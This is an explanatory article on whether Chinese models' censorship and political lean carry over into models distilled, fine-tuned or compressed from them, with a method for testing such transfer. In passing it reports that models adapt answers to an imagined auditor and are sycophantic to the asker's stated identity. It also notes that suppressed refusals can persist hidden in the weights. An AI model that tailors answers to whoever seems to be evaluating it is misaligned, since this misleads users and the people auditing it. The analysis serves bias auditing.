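(A few answers are missing for the GPT-OSS models, so the gaps don't exactly equal the differences between the columns.)

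V4 Flash was much more evasive about China than about other countries, but the student was not. Yu and colleagues found that the student's gap in evasiveness between China and other countries was 1.82 points lower than the untouched model's, whereas inherited bias would have raised it. The difference between the student and the untouched model was not statistically significant.

Over all 152 pairs, the gap was 32.02 points for the teacher, 3.94 for the untouched model, 3.70 for the self-distilled one and 2.58 for the taught student. These averages imply that the gap on the economic pairs alone was roughly 19 points for the teacher and 7 for each version of GPT-OSS. The untouched model wasn't trained on V4 Flash's text in this experiment, so this distillation can't have caused its 7-point gap. That gap may reflect a slight evasiveness about the Chinese economy or differences in difficulty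 between the paired questions. Someone who tested only the taught student could have mistaken its similar gap for inherited censorship.

### How much the null result shows

The judges are unlikely to have missed a large effect. According to the company's founder, posting as cgorlla in *Show HN*, their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human scores. All four judges come from American companies and might have similar standards for a frank answer about China. This could inflate the teacher's gap, but it would affect the taught and untouched versions of GPT-OSS about equally.

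The training gave censorship little opportunity to pass. The founder states that the data contained nothing sensitive in China. A critic in the same discussion called this "a very big disclaimer" and compared it to looking for censorship in a dataset about forestry. One reply was that sensitive questions would have let the student learn censorship directly, so leaving them out was the only way to test for subliminal learning. Both points are reasonable. The experiment tests only one route by which censorship could pass, the one that earlier work had given the least reason to expect between unrelated models.

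The dataset was also small. Another commenter quotes the company's write-up as listing 176 examples based on the student's own attempts and 181 completions for supervised fine-tuning. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 number lists were often too few for transfer even when the teacher and student were the same model. Financial solutions are longer than number lists, so the counts aren't directly comparable. But a small dataset doesn't always prevent transfer. With on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the full effect from a few hundred texts reused many times.

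It is also unclear how much the student learned from DeepSeek V4 Flash. In every repetition, the self-distilled model did as well on financial reasoning as the one taught by V4 Flash. The founder describes a method that inserts a hint where the model goes wrong and then trains it on the next 100 tokens of the corrected solution. If correcting the model's mistakes produced most of the improvement, the student may have learned little from V4 Flash and so had little chance to acquire its censorship.

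CTGT has a commercial interest in the result because it sells distilled models and benefits if customers stop worrying about distillation. Its founder told Semafor, which first reported the research, that companies in regulated industries hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because they fear inherited censorship. But Semafor reports that the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese ones, and the finding that a model can teach itself equally well is better advertising for them than the finding about DeepSeek.

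CTGT has published its prompts, scoring instructions and code, so others can run the same test on other student models. They can't fully repeat CTGT's own test, because the company offers the 120-billion-weight models only through a website that allows a few questions. It has released weights only for a smaller self-distilled model, which had no Chinese teacher.

### Why the result fits the earlier evidence

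The CTGT student's result is what the theory would predict. GPT-OSS and V4 Flash have different starting weights, so training GPT-OSS to imitate V4 Flash's financial reasoning does not systematically push it towards V4 Flash's censorship. The Nemotron student's failure to learn letter counting is a close parallel. A small effect, like that of the cat-loving Qwen on Llama, could still exist, because a rise of a few percent in a rare behaviour would be hard to detect in 76 pairs.

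The result also doesn't conflict with the refusals about Taiwan and Tibet in R1's Llama-based student. That student's training set included general conversation, and a student can learn what its teacher writes even if the two models started from different weights. If CTGT had included V4 Flash's answers to questions about Chinese history, the theory of subliminal learning would have given no reason to expect a student free of bias.

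The unrelated data, the different starting weights and the small dataset would each make a null result more likely, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. CTGT plans to train a Chinese model such as Qwen next, and its founder expects transfer to be most likely in that case. The theory concerns shared starting weights, though, and Qwen's are as unrelated to DeepSeek's as GPT-OSS's are. A more informative test would train one copy of V3-Base on mathematics from R1 and another on mathematics from a version of R1 with the censorship removed. All the models would then share their starting weights, and a difference between the two trained copies would be evidence that censorship had passed through the mathematics.

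CTGT measured no carry-over of censorship, but some press coverage reported the opposite. On August 13, the Swedish business site Realtid published Staunstrup (2026), *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* ("Chinese censorship leaks into American AI"). The article presents CTGT's experiment as showing that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit Beijing's censorship, though not always in full. It links to Semafor's report, which gives the result correctly.

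CTGT started with an American model that scored about the same on Chinese subjects as on others, and the training left it that way. Since CTGT didn't remove any censorship, Semafor was wrong in its own commentary to treat the result as a sign that censorship is easy to remove, and to infer that other safeguards must be too.

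## Building on the biased model's own weights

DeepSeek's censorship could have reached CTGT's American model only through the training text. A company that instead downloads R1 or one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trains it further starts with whatever biases are in the weights. Many developers work this way. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025 were built on Qwen models.

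### Why further training can hide a behaviour without removing it

Suppose a user asks a derived model about the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and the model can begin with either a frank answer or its parent's stock refusal. Let $m$ be the score of the frank opening minus the score of the refusal. If no other opening is likely, the probability of a refusal is

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

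Training on frank answers raises $m$. As in distillation, each step pushes on $m$ in proportion to the probability of the refusal, so the push weakens as the training succeeds. The model refuses half the time at $m = 0$ and 0.7% of the time at $m = 5$, where the push is about 75 times weaker. But the refusal is still the second most likely response, and anything that lowers $m$ by 5 brings the rate back to 50%. A question in another language, a different system prompt or a small change to the weights could do this.

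Most companies also have no reason to train on such questions. A developer who adapts Qwen to help with holiday bookings trains it on conversations about bookings. This training affects its answers about Tiananmen only indirectly, by changing weights involved in both subjects, so the censorship might weaken, stay the same or grow.

A model can lean politically without giving stock refusals, so a developer who removes the refusals may leave the lean in place. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a model on 64,000 examples of text scripted by the Chinese state. The original model called China an autocracy, while the retrained one described it as democratic and brought up the Communist Party's concept of "people's democracy".

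### How far Chinese models lean

Chinese models differ in how pro-China their answers are, and the same model can lean differently from one setting to the next. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of open-ended political questions. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the Chinese government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or favoured government authority. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with mixed answers scored as 0.

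Some Chinese models openly criticized China. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. A developer who checks a derived model only for refusals could therefore miss most of its political bias.

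Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger in Chinese models. A system prompt stating that the model worked for a US company generally reduced the Chinese models' lean, and running them inside software for coding agents typically did too. Forcing a yes-or-no answer sometimes changed the results substantially, and the models then reasoned more often about which response the test expected.

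Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated the effect of a model's origin from that of the prompt's language. They created 36,000 prompts by combining 100 everyday writing requests, such as a request for a report outline, with 60 political issues, three framings and two languages. Four models answered every prompt, and a judge model classified each text as favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards the issue. The table shows the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of unfavourable ones for the 30 issues concerning China.

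| Model | Origin | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | −22.2 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −18.0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3 | China | −14.3 | 28.2 |

In English, even the Chinese models wrote unfavourable texts more often than favourable ones. They were on average about 9 points more favourable than the American models in English and 24 points more favourable in Chinese. A more positive tone in Chinese can't explain their whole shift, because they became less favourable on American issues when they wrote in Chinese.

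To compare the two effects, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are. With $M$ for their average, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

and equals 0 when the distributions are identical. Averaged over the issues, it was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. Language tended to matter more on Chinese issues, and origin on American ones. A favourable text isn't always favourable to Beijing, however, since the issues include the NBA's stance on pro-democracy protesters in Hong Kong.

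A product that praises the Chinese government in Chinese may therefore not be built on a Chinese model. In the study that Fortune describes, Claude Opus's Chinese answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English ones 88.2% of the time, and GPT-4o's were 84% of the time. A narrow test can also miss the effect of language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and only GPT-4o Mini got a perfect score in both languages. Yet the same model's answers shifted by almost 36 points on Lim and Röttger's broader set of issues.

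The German company Aleph Alpha published another benchmark on September 28, 2026, with 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) ("Chinese AI sometimes answers with propaganda, sometimes prefers to refuse"), six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each gave balanced answers to 17% to 41% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 70% and Mistral Small for 92%. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of them, which fits Ozerov's finding that DeepSeek's models refuse more often than their Chinese competitors. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, so it has a commercial interest in these differences.

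The bias can also appear when the question doesn't mention China. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies asked models about human rights, political opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Its paper *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that Moonshot's Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers left out the other country entirely.

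Lists of rules that a model writes about itself are weaker evidence. The China Media Project (2026) asked Qwen about China's international reputation and inserted a sentence at the start of Qwen's reasoning trace about remembering what its fine-tuning had taught it to say about China. Qwen then wrote that it had guidelines to follow, including one to be positive (Axios, *Chinese AI models push pro-China views*, 2026). The inserted sentence assumed that such guidelines existed, so Qwen may have invented them to complete the text.

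### Where R1's censorship comes from

Users of R1 may see different amounts of censorship depending on who runs the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and measured how far each model's answers deviated from those of mostly Western baseline models. R1 deviated more than the baseline models in all ten categories, but the version hosted by Amazon's AWS did not. On American politics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable.

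This seems to conflict with Naseh and colleagues' finding that R1's censorship persists when people run it on their own machines. AWS may have used a prompt format that prevents empty traces, but the comparison doesn't test this. Other evidence suggests the bias is in the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both R1 and Qwen3.

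### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. Human experts first identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. The company then built a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages and used it to find user questions that matched them with high confidence. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes these steps from the company's announcement, which also says that Perplexity used only questions from users who had given explicit permission.

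The search produced 40,000 prompts, according to The Decoder, and Perplexity collected factual responses to them. It then trained R1 on this material with Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 software. eWeek gives the example of a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 avoided a forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis and raised the possibility of Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

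Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes an evaluation with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and judge models estimated how likely each model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 matched R1 on several benchmarks of mathematics and reasoning, so the training doesn't seem to have weakened the model's reasoning.

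Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version with 70 billion weights, using the same search for refused topics that they had applied to R1's Llama-based student. They compared the model as Perplexity had published it, with each weight stored in 16 bits, to a copy that stored each weight in 8 bits. This form of compression, called quantisation, saves memory by rounding the weights.

The compressed copy refused to discuss ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, and the 16-bit copy refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy reasoned and then described the protests. The compressed copy produced an empty trace and the stock refusal that R1 and its students use, including the line about being a helpful AI assistant. Rounding the weights can't add a new sentence to a model, so the refusal must still have been in the weights after Perplexity's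 training.

Rager and colleagues don't establish why compression brought the censorship back. Perhaps the training had made frank answers only slightly more likely than refusals, so that small rounding errors were enough to make refusals more likely again. Compression doesn't always have this effect. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites work in which researchers used compression or targeted editing to remove the weights most associated with R1's censorship, and the model then answered sensitive questions.

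The difference between the copies affected users. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been running the compressed model, although Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. The company fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Rager and colleagues didn't test the full model, which has 671 billion weights, so R1 1776 may be either more or less sensitive to compression than what they tested.

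### Derived models from Japan

Perplexity set out to remove censorship, but developers who adapt a Chinese model for another purpose may never address it. A study from Japan, *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025), shows how much their results can vary. It identified 19 public Japanese models derived from Qwen or DeepSeek and tested four Qwen-based ones from three companies.

The 300 test questions came from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help developers comply with China's rules on AI. The questions concerned overthrowing the state, damaging its interests or image, and dividing the country. A program searched the answers for phrases that signalled refusal, such as "I cannot answer", or reservation, such as "As an AI language model".

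Two of the derived models never used these phrases. A third used them in 11% of its answers and the fourth in 35.7%. The average was 40.7% for 17 Chinese models and 5.8% for four Llama models. Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and confirmed that two of the four derived models had lost much of the Chinese models' political character. The other two still gave some answers in line with Chinese government policy. One called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", and the other called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent.

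These figures don't show how much censorship each company's training removed. The study doesn't name the derived models, so readers can't compare each one with its parent, and the nine Qwen models it tested ranged from 29.7% to 67.0%. All four derived models had trained on Japanese text, so that alone can't explain why two kept refusing and two didn't. Some companies may have started from a version of Qwen that had not yet been trained to refuse.

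Some refusals may also reflect ordinary caution. One question was how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, which an uncensored model might also decline to answer. Llama 2 13B, an American model, refused or hedged on 21.3% of the questions. The questions were also all in Chinese, while most users of a Japanese product would write in Japanese.

A low refusal rate doesn't rule out a political lean. Willison (2024) describes an informal test in which Qwen 2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English, but some of its replies were nationalist propaganda. The tester found little or no sign of the problem in some Dolphin models, which other developers had derived from Qwen 2. In Ozerov's newer tests, some fine-tuned versions of Qwen endorsed official positions less often than the original, but the original's lean could still "creep out".

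Users may not know that such a model was built on a Chinese one. Some of the 19 Japanese models appear as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research organisation.

### The dispute over American products

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published their committees' report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees warn that developers can rename a model and build it into their own software. The software then behaves as the original model was trained to, but users can't tell where the model came from. The committees also warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

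IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the companies in the report use these models on a large scale. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months. The chairs want a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt.

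R1 1776 is a clear precedent for the warning about evaluations, because its compressed version refused questions that the evaluated version answered. Two of the four Japanese models showed no refusals, so the claim that every product carries its parent model's behaviour is too broad, at least for censorship. It is also unclear how often political bias would matter in customer support. Ozerov found that, even in routine tasks, some models insert official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. An assistant that helps guests find rooms in Taipei could plausibly do this, but so could one not built on a Chinese model, since OpenAI's most recent image model did it too.

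Critics of a ban argue that companies can change the models they download. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that Chinese models are "raw materials". Semafor also relied on CTGT's result, but CTGT's student model never contained DeepSeek's weights. The result is therefore weak evidence about a customised Qwen at Airbnb or Composer 2, the coding model the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. The Japanese models and the uncompressed R1 1776 are better evidence that developers can reduce inherited censorship.

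A ban on Chinese weights would also not stop bias from spreading through training text. Jarvis AI reports that Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 followed the Chinese party line in 17% of its answers on Aleph Alpha's benchmark. Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 training examples generated with DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million (0.04%). That is far below the share of censored answers in the data Naseh and colleagues used to train a student model to censor. Retraining the Nvidia model without those examples would show whether they were responsible.

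## How to test whether a bias has been passed on

To find out where a finished product's bias came from, a tester has to give the same questions to several models and compare the results. A bias score for the product alone, such as the 17% that Aleph Alpha reported for Nvidia's model, doesn't show the source. The same method works for political lean, censorship and stereotypes, although each needs its own questions.

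### Four models and one set of questions

The test compares four models:

- The source is the reasoning model that might pass on its bias.
- The untouched base is the model the developer started from, before any contact with the source.
- The self-distilled control is a copy of that base, trained by the same method and on the same subject, but on its own corrected output.
- The product is the model that users get.

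The tester writes matched pairs of prompts for one type of bias. For political lean, a pair might ask for an assessment of the same tax plan under two parties' names. Every model answers every prompt several times, and people or judge models score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The tester then calculates each model's matched gap, which is the difference between its scores on the two prompts in a pair. The tester should use the exact version of the product on sale, with its usual system prompt, language and compression. For example, Perplexity's R1 1776 refused questions only in the compressed form its customers were using.

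| Matched gaps to compare | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Source and untouched base | Whether the source has a bias to pass on |
| Product and untouched base | The total change during development |
| Self-distilled control and untouched base | The effect of the training method and subject |
| Product and self-distilled control | The effect of learning from the source's text |

The test needs a control because further training can shift a model's political score whatever the text is about. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning models on politically rich text didn't shift their scores differently from fine-tuning them on neutral text. A student model that moved left after training on a left-leaning teacher's mathematics might have moved as far after training on anyone's mathematics.

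CTGT's smaller, 20-billion-weight models also changed without a Chinese teacher. Yu and colleagues found a matched gap on political subjects of 3.74 points for the untouched model and −3.16 for the self-distilled one. Much of this change could be noise, because only 36 of the 76 pairs for the first model and 33 for the second had usable answers to both questions. Missing answers may even have reversed the sign of the untouched model's gap, which was positive although the model's average score was lower on Chinese subjects than on others (28.35 against 30.32). A tester should compare the four models on pairs that all of them completed, and also report the missing answers, since a failure to answer can itself be censorship.

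In a hand-off, the developer trains nothing. The base is the second model answering alone, and the product is the same model answering from the source's trace. A useful control is to have the second model answer from a trace it wrote in an earlier run, which shows whether merely reading a trace changes the gap.

For a derived model, the untouched base is the source, which already has the bias. The tester therefore needs an outside reference, such as a similar model without the bias, and ideally also a copy of that model after the same further training. Comparing the derived model with these references shows how much of the original bias is left. This test is less exact than the one for a distilled student because the reference model also differs from the source in other ways.

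### Removing and exchanging traces

These comparisons show whether a bias reached the answers, but not whether it passed through the reasoning trace. A tester who can control the trace can have each model answer again with an empty one. The change in the gap shows whether thinking makes the model more or less biased. This change doesn't show how much of the bias passes through the trace when the model thinks, because a model may use different shortcuts when it has to answer without thinking.

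Exchanging traces answers that question. Within one model, the tester moves the traces for Party B's tax plan to the question about Party A's, as in the earlier example. Between models, the tester has the untouched base answer from the product's traces and the product answer from the base's. The matched gaps might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Model that writes the answer | With the base's traces | With the product's traces |
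|---|---|---|
| Untouched base | 2 points | 8 points |
| Product | 4 points | 12 points |

Development raised the gap from 2 points to 12. Changing only the traces raises it by 6 or 8 points, depending on which model answers, while changing only the model that answers raises it by 2 or 4, depending on which traces it is given. Most of the added bias therefore comes through the product's traces, and retraining only the final answers would leave most of it in place.

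Exchanged text can have a weaker effect than text the model would have written itself, as Macar and colleagues found with decisions about blackmail. To check for this, the tester can replace a trace with another that the same model wrote for the same question. If the gap changes, the exchange itself is affecting the answers.

### A transfer ratio

A simple ratio, introduced here for the purpose, expresses how far development moved the product towards the source. With $g$ for a matched gap and $P$, $B$ and $S$ for the product, the untouched base and the source, the transfer ratio is

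$$T = \frac{g_P - g_B}{g_S - g_B}$$

It is 0 if the product is as biased as its base and 1 (100%) if it is as biased as the source. A negative ratio means that the product moved away from the source. For CTGT's 76 political pairs,

$$T = \frac{-1.39 - 0.43}{45.45 - 0.43} = \frac{-1.82}{45.02} \approx -0.04$$

or about −4%. Using the self-distilled model in place of the untouched base also gives about −4%, and using all 152 pairs gives about −5%.

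The ratio depends on how the tester summarises the pairs. Yu and colleagues also report how often a model scored as more censored on the Chinese question than on its partner. On the political pairs, this happened 87% of the time for the teacher, 43% for the untouched model and 49% for the taught student, which gives a ratio of (49 − 43) / (87 − 43), or about 14%. But for the self-distilled control, which never saw DeepSeek's text, the share was 54% and the ratio 25%, so it is hard to attribute the student's 14% to the teacher.

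When the source and the base are about equally biased, the ratio is useless. R1 scored 96.6 on the stereotype benchmark BBQ and V3 scored 96.7. If a product built on V3 scored 96.0, the formula would give 700%, although all three scores are within a point of each other. The tester should report the differences in points here. A product that had picked up only the source's refusals about Taiwan could also have a low overall ratio, because an average can hide bias inherited on a single subject.

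### Why "no significant difference" doesn't establish absence

Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the taught student and the untouched model. Such a result can mean that the difference is small or that the test was too small to detect it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with claims that compression preserves a model's performance, points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect anything.

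A confidence interval gives the range of differences consistent with the data. The share of pairs on which the Chinese answer scored as more censored was 6 percentage points higher for the taught student than for the untouched model. If the two models' results are treated as independent samples, the 90% interval runs from about −8 to 20 points, which corresponds to transfer ratios from about −17% (away from the teacher) to 44% (toward it). The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the count leaves out the size of each gap and the calculation treats the results as independent even though both models answered the same questions. An interval based on the individual scores would be more informative.

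To support a claim that no important bias was passed on, the tester chooses in advance a margin $m$, the smallest change that would matter. The tester then usually runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of $m$ or more and the other to rule out a fall of $m$ or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$, and the tester can call the models equivalent within that margin.

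*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives a worked example with listeners' ratings of two audio systems on a five-point scale. The ratings differed by 0.115 on average, with a standard error of 0.069. Adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives an interval from 0.002 to 0.229, which lies within the chosen margin of 0.25.

The same method works for a change in the matched gap. A margin of 4.5 points would be a tenth of the distance between CTGT's teacher and its untouched model. With an invented standard error of 1.5 points, the 90% interval around the −1.82-point change would run from −4.3 to 0.6, and the models would be equivalent within the margin. With a standard error of 5 points, also invented, the interval would run from −10.0 to 6.4, and the test would be inconclusive. Both results would count as "no significant difference". For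 an interval around the transfer ratio itself, the tester can draw new sets of pairs at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the ratio each time. That interval includes the uncertainty about the teacher's gap.

The margin is a judgement about how large a difference matters, so the tester has to justify it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set it at 5 points because a known gap between groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. For the invented CTGT examples, that would be 4.3 and 10.0 points.

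A large test can instead find a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean versions of puzzles. Four models showed a detectable difference, but it was at most 4.8 percentage points, well inside the 10-point margin. A test for bias might likewise detect an inherited bias that no user would notice.

The number of pairs needed grows quickly as the margin shrinks. If the change in the gap varies from pair to pair with standard deviation $s$, and the true average change is zero, a test with an 80% chance of establishing equivalence needs about

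$$n = \left(\frac{2.93\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

pairs. With $s = 20$ (another invented figure) and $m = 4.5$, this is about 170 pairs. Halving the margin would require four times as many. Repeating the same prompts makes each score more reliable but doesn't replace new pairs, because a few unusual subjects can still determine the average.

### Forced choices and open answers

Two models can be equivalent on a test that measures political lean badly. Many studies use an agree-or-disagree questionnaire such as the Political Compass Test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends this choice on the grounds that open answers would have taken too much computing power for the millions of responses it collected.

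A model may tend to agree with whatever it reads, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses open answers, which are closer to ordinary use, as well as multiple choice. *MillStone* (2025) cites evidence that the choice of format strongly affects the output. It also describes a study that generated 2.49 million open prompts using issues and templates from real conversations.

Comparing all four models' answers to the same questionnaire cancels out any tendency they share, but not one that appears during training. A student that has learned to agree more readily will seem to move left if most of the propositions are left-wing, and right if most are right-wing. Including each proposition in both a positive and a negative form would reveal this.

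### Who seems to be asking

A model's answers also depend on who it takes the user to be. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three political questionnaires and varied only a sentence about the person asking. They collected 30,990 responses. On 500 questions that divide American voters, they measured how often a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans:

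| Stated identity of the asker | Answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Telling the models that the asker was an academic who audits AI systems changed the share by no more than 5 points for any model. When the researchers didn't identify the asker and had the models guess who it was, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer this person wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that ordinary tests partly measure how a model adapts to an imagined auditor.

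They also report that the models that leaned furthest left when the asker stated no identity moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign that the models adapt to the user, but the evidence is weak because there were only six models and each model's starting position is part of both quantities being correlated.

Models differ in how much they adapt to the asker's stated identity, and this matters when testing for transmission. On a version of the Political Compass scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), R1 scored −1.26 and GPT-4o −1.12 when no identity was stated. For the conservative asker, R1 scored 0.73 and GPT-4o −0.50. If one of these models were the source and the other the base, they would look almost equally biased with no stated identity but far apart with the conservative asker. The tester should therefore repeat the comparison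 with several stated identities, because a product might inherit its source's tendency to adapt without inheriting a fixed lean.

### Paired political prompts

A model can treat two sides differently without stating an opinion on either. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* by giving models matching requests about subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to criticise the religion as a whole and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements.

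Phan and colleagues use two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge model checks both answers together for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats for only one side. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates how useful each answer is on its own. A model that hedges on everything scores well on sentiment and badly on helpfulness, while one that argues for whatever the user requests does the reverse. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 33.2% for sentiment and 78.8% for helpfulness, compared with 38.0% and 76.3% for GPT-5.5.

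Helpfulness Consistency is an average of separate ratings, so it can miss unequal treatment. If its three levels are evenly spaced, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same score as a model that half-helps both. Sentiment Consistency doesn't record which side a model favours, so a left-leaning source and a right-leaning product could have the same low score. To trace a bias, the tester should keep the direction, for example by subtracting the rating for the right-wing subject from the rating for its left-wing partner.

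No two political subjects correspond exactly, so honest accounts of Obama and Reagan will differ. Comparing the product with its unmodified base model removes most of this problem, because both answer the same imperfectly matched pairs of questions.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

A test published in June 2026 shows how much results can depend on the format. Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen political questions for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* and sorted the answers by hand, according to whether they contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The system prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with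 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A 30-word limit leaves little room for both sides of an argument, so a model may have to drop material it would normally include. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude generally has more space for context. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini. All three companies have an interest in appearing neutral, and Schaul's article doesn't describe how they tried to repeat the test.

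The Post asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable. Chance variation was therefore small under that prompt, but a format that makes one-sided answers more likely would do so all five times. The questions and most of the prompt came from an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had allowed longer answers. One of them, Andrew Hall, told Stanford's business school that political quizzes don't really mimic how people use these models.

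Sorting answers into left and right has its own problems. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, and the Post counted its answers as presenting both sides. The Decoder notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model might have to treat facts as opinions to get a balanced score.

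The Post's figures also show why a product's score needs a baseline. GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning answers 80% of the time. Suppose a developer trained it on DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers and the figure fell to 75%. The training would have made the model less one-sided, but if only the product were tested, it would seem to have taken on most of DeepSeek's lean. To check whether the word limit affects this comparison, the tester could run all four models with a 30-word limit, a 150-word limit and no limit. If the transfer ratio changes greatly, the result depends partly on the format.

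### Errors by the judge

Most large tests rely on judge models, whose mistakes distort the scores in a predictable way. Let $\theta$ be the true share of biased answers, $q_1$ the share of biased answers that the judge recognises and $q_0$ the share of unbiased answers that it correctly passes. The share it will label as biased is, on average,

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that misses 10% of positive cases and wrongly flags 30% of negative ones. For a model that is never biased, it would report a rate of 30%, and for one that is always biased, 90%. The tester can estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ by having people label a sample of answers, then recover the true share:

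$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With this judge, a real gap of 40 points is measured as 24, because the judge's errors multiply every difference by $q_0 + q_1 - 1 = 0.6$. This factor cancels out of the transfer ratio only if the judge has the same error rates for every model and for both prompts in a pair. A judge that recognises DeepSeek's stock phrases but misses the same omission in a student's fluent prose would understate how much of the bias the student inherited. The sample for human labelling should therefore include answers from all four models and to both prompts in the pairs.

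CTGT's judges gave scores that correlated closely with human scores. But a few heavily censored answers can produce a high correlation even if the judges are poor at detecting small differences, and the comparison between student and base depends on small differences.

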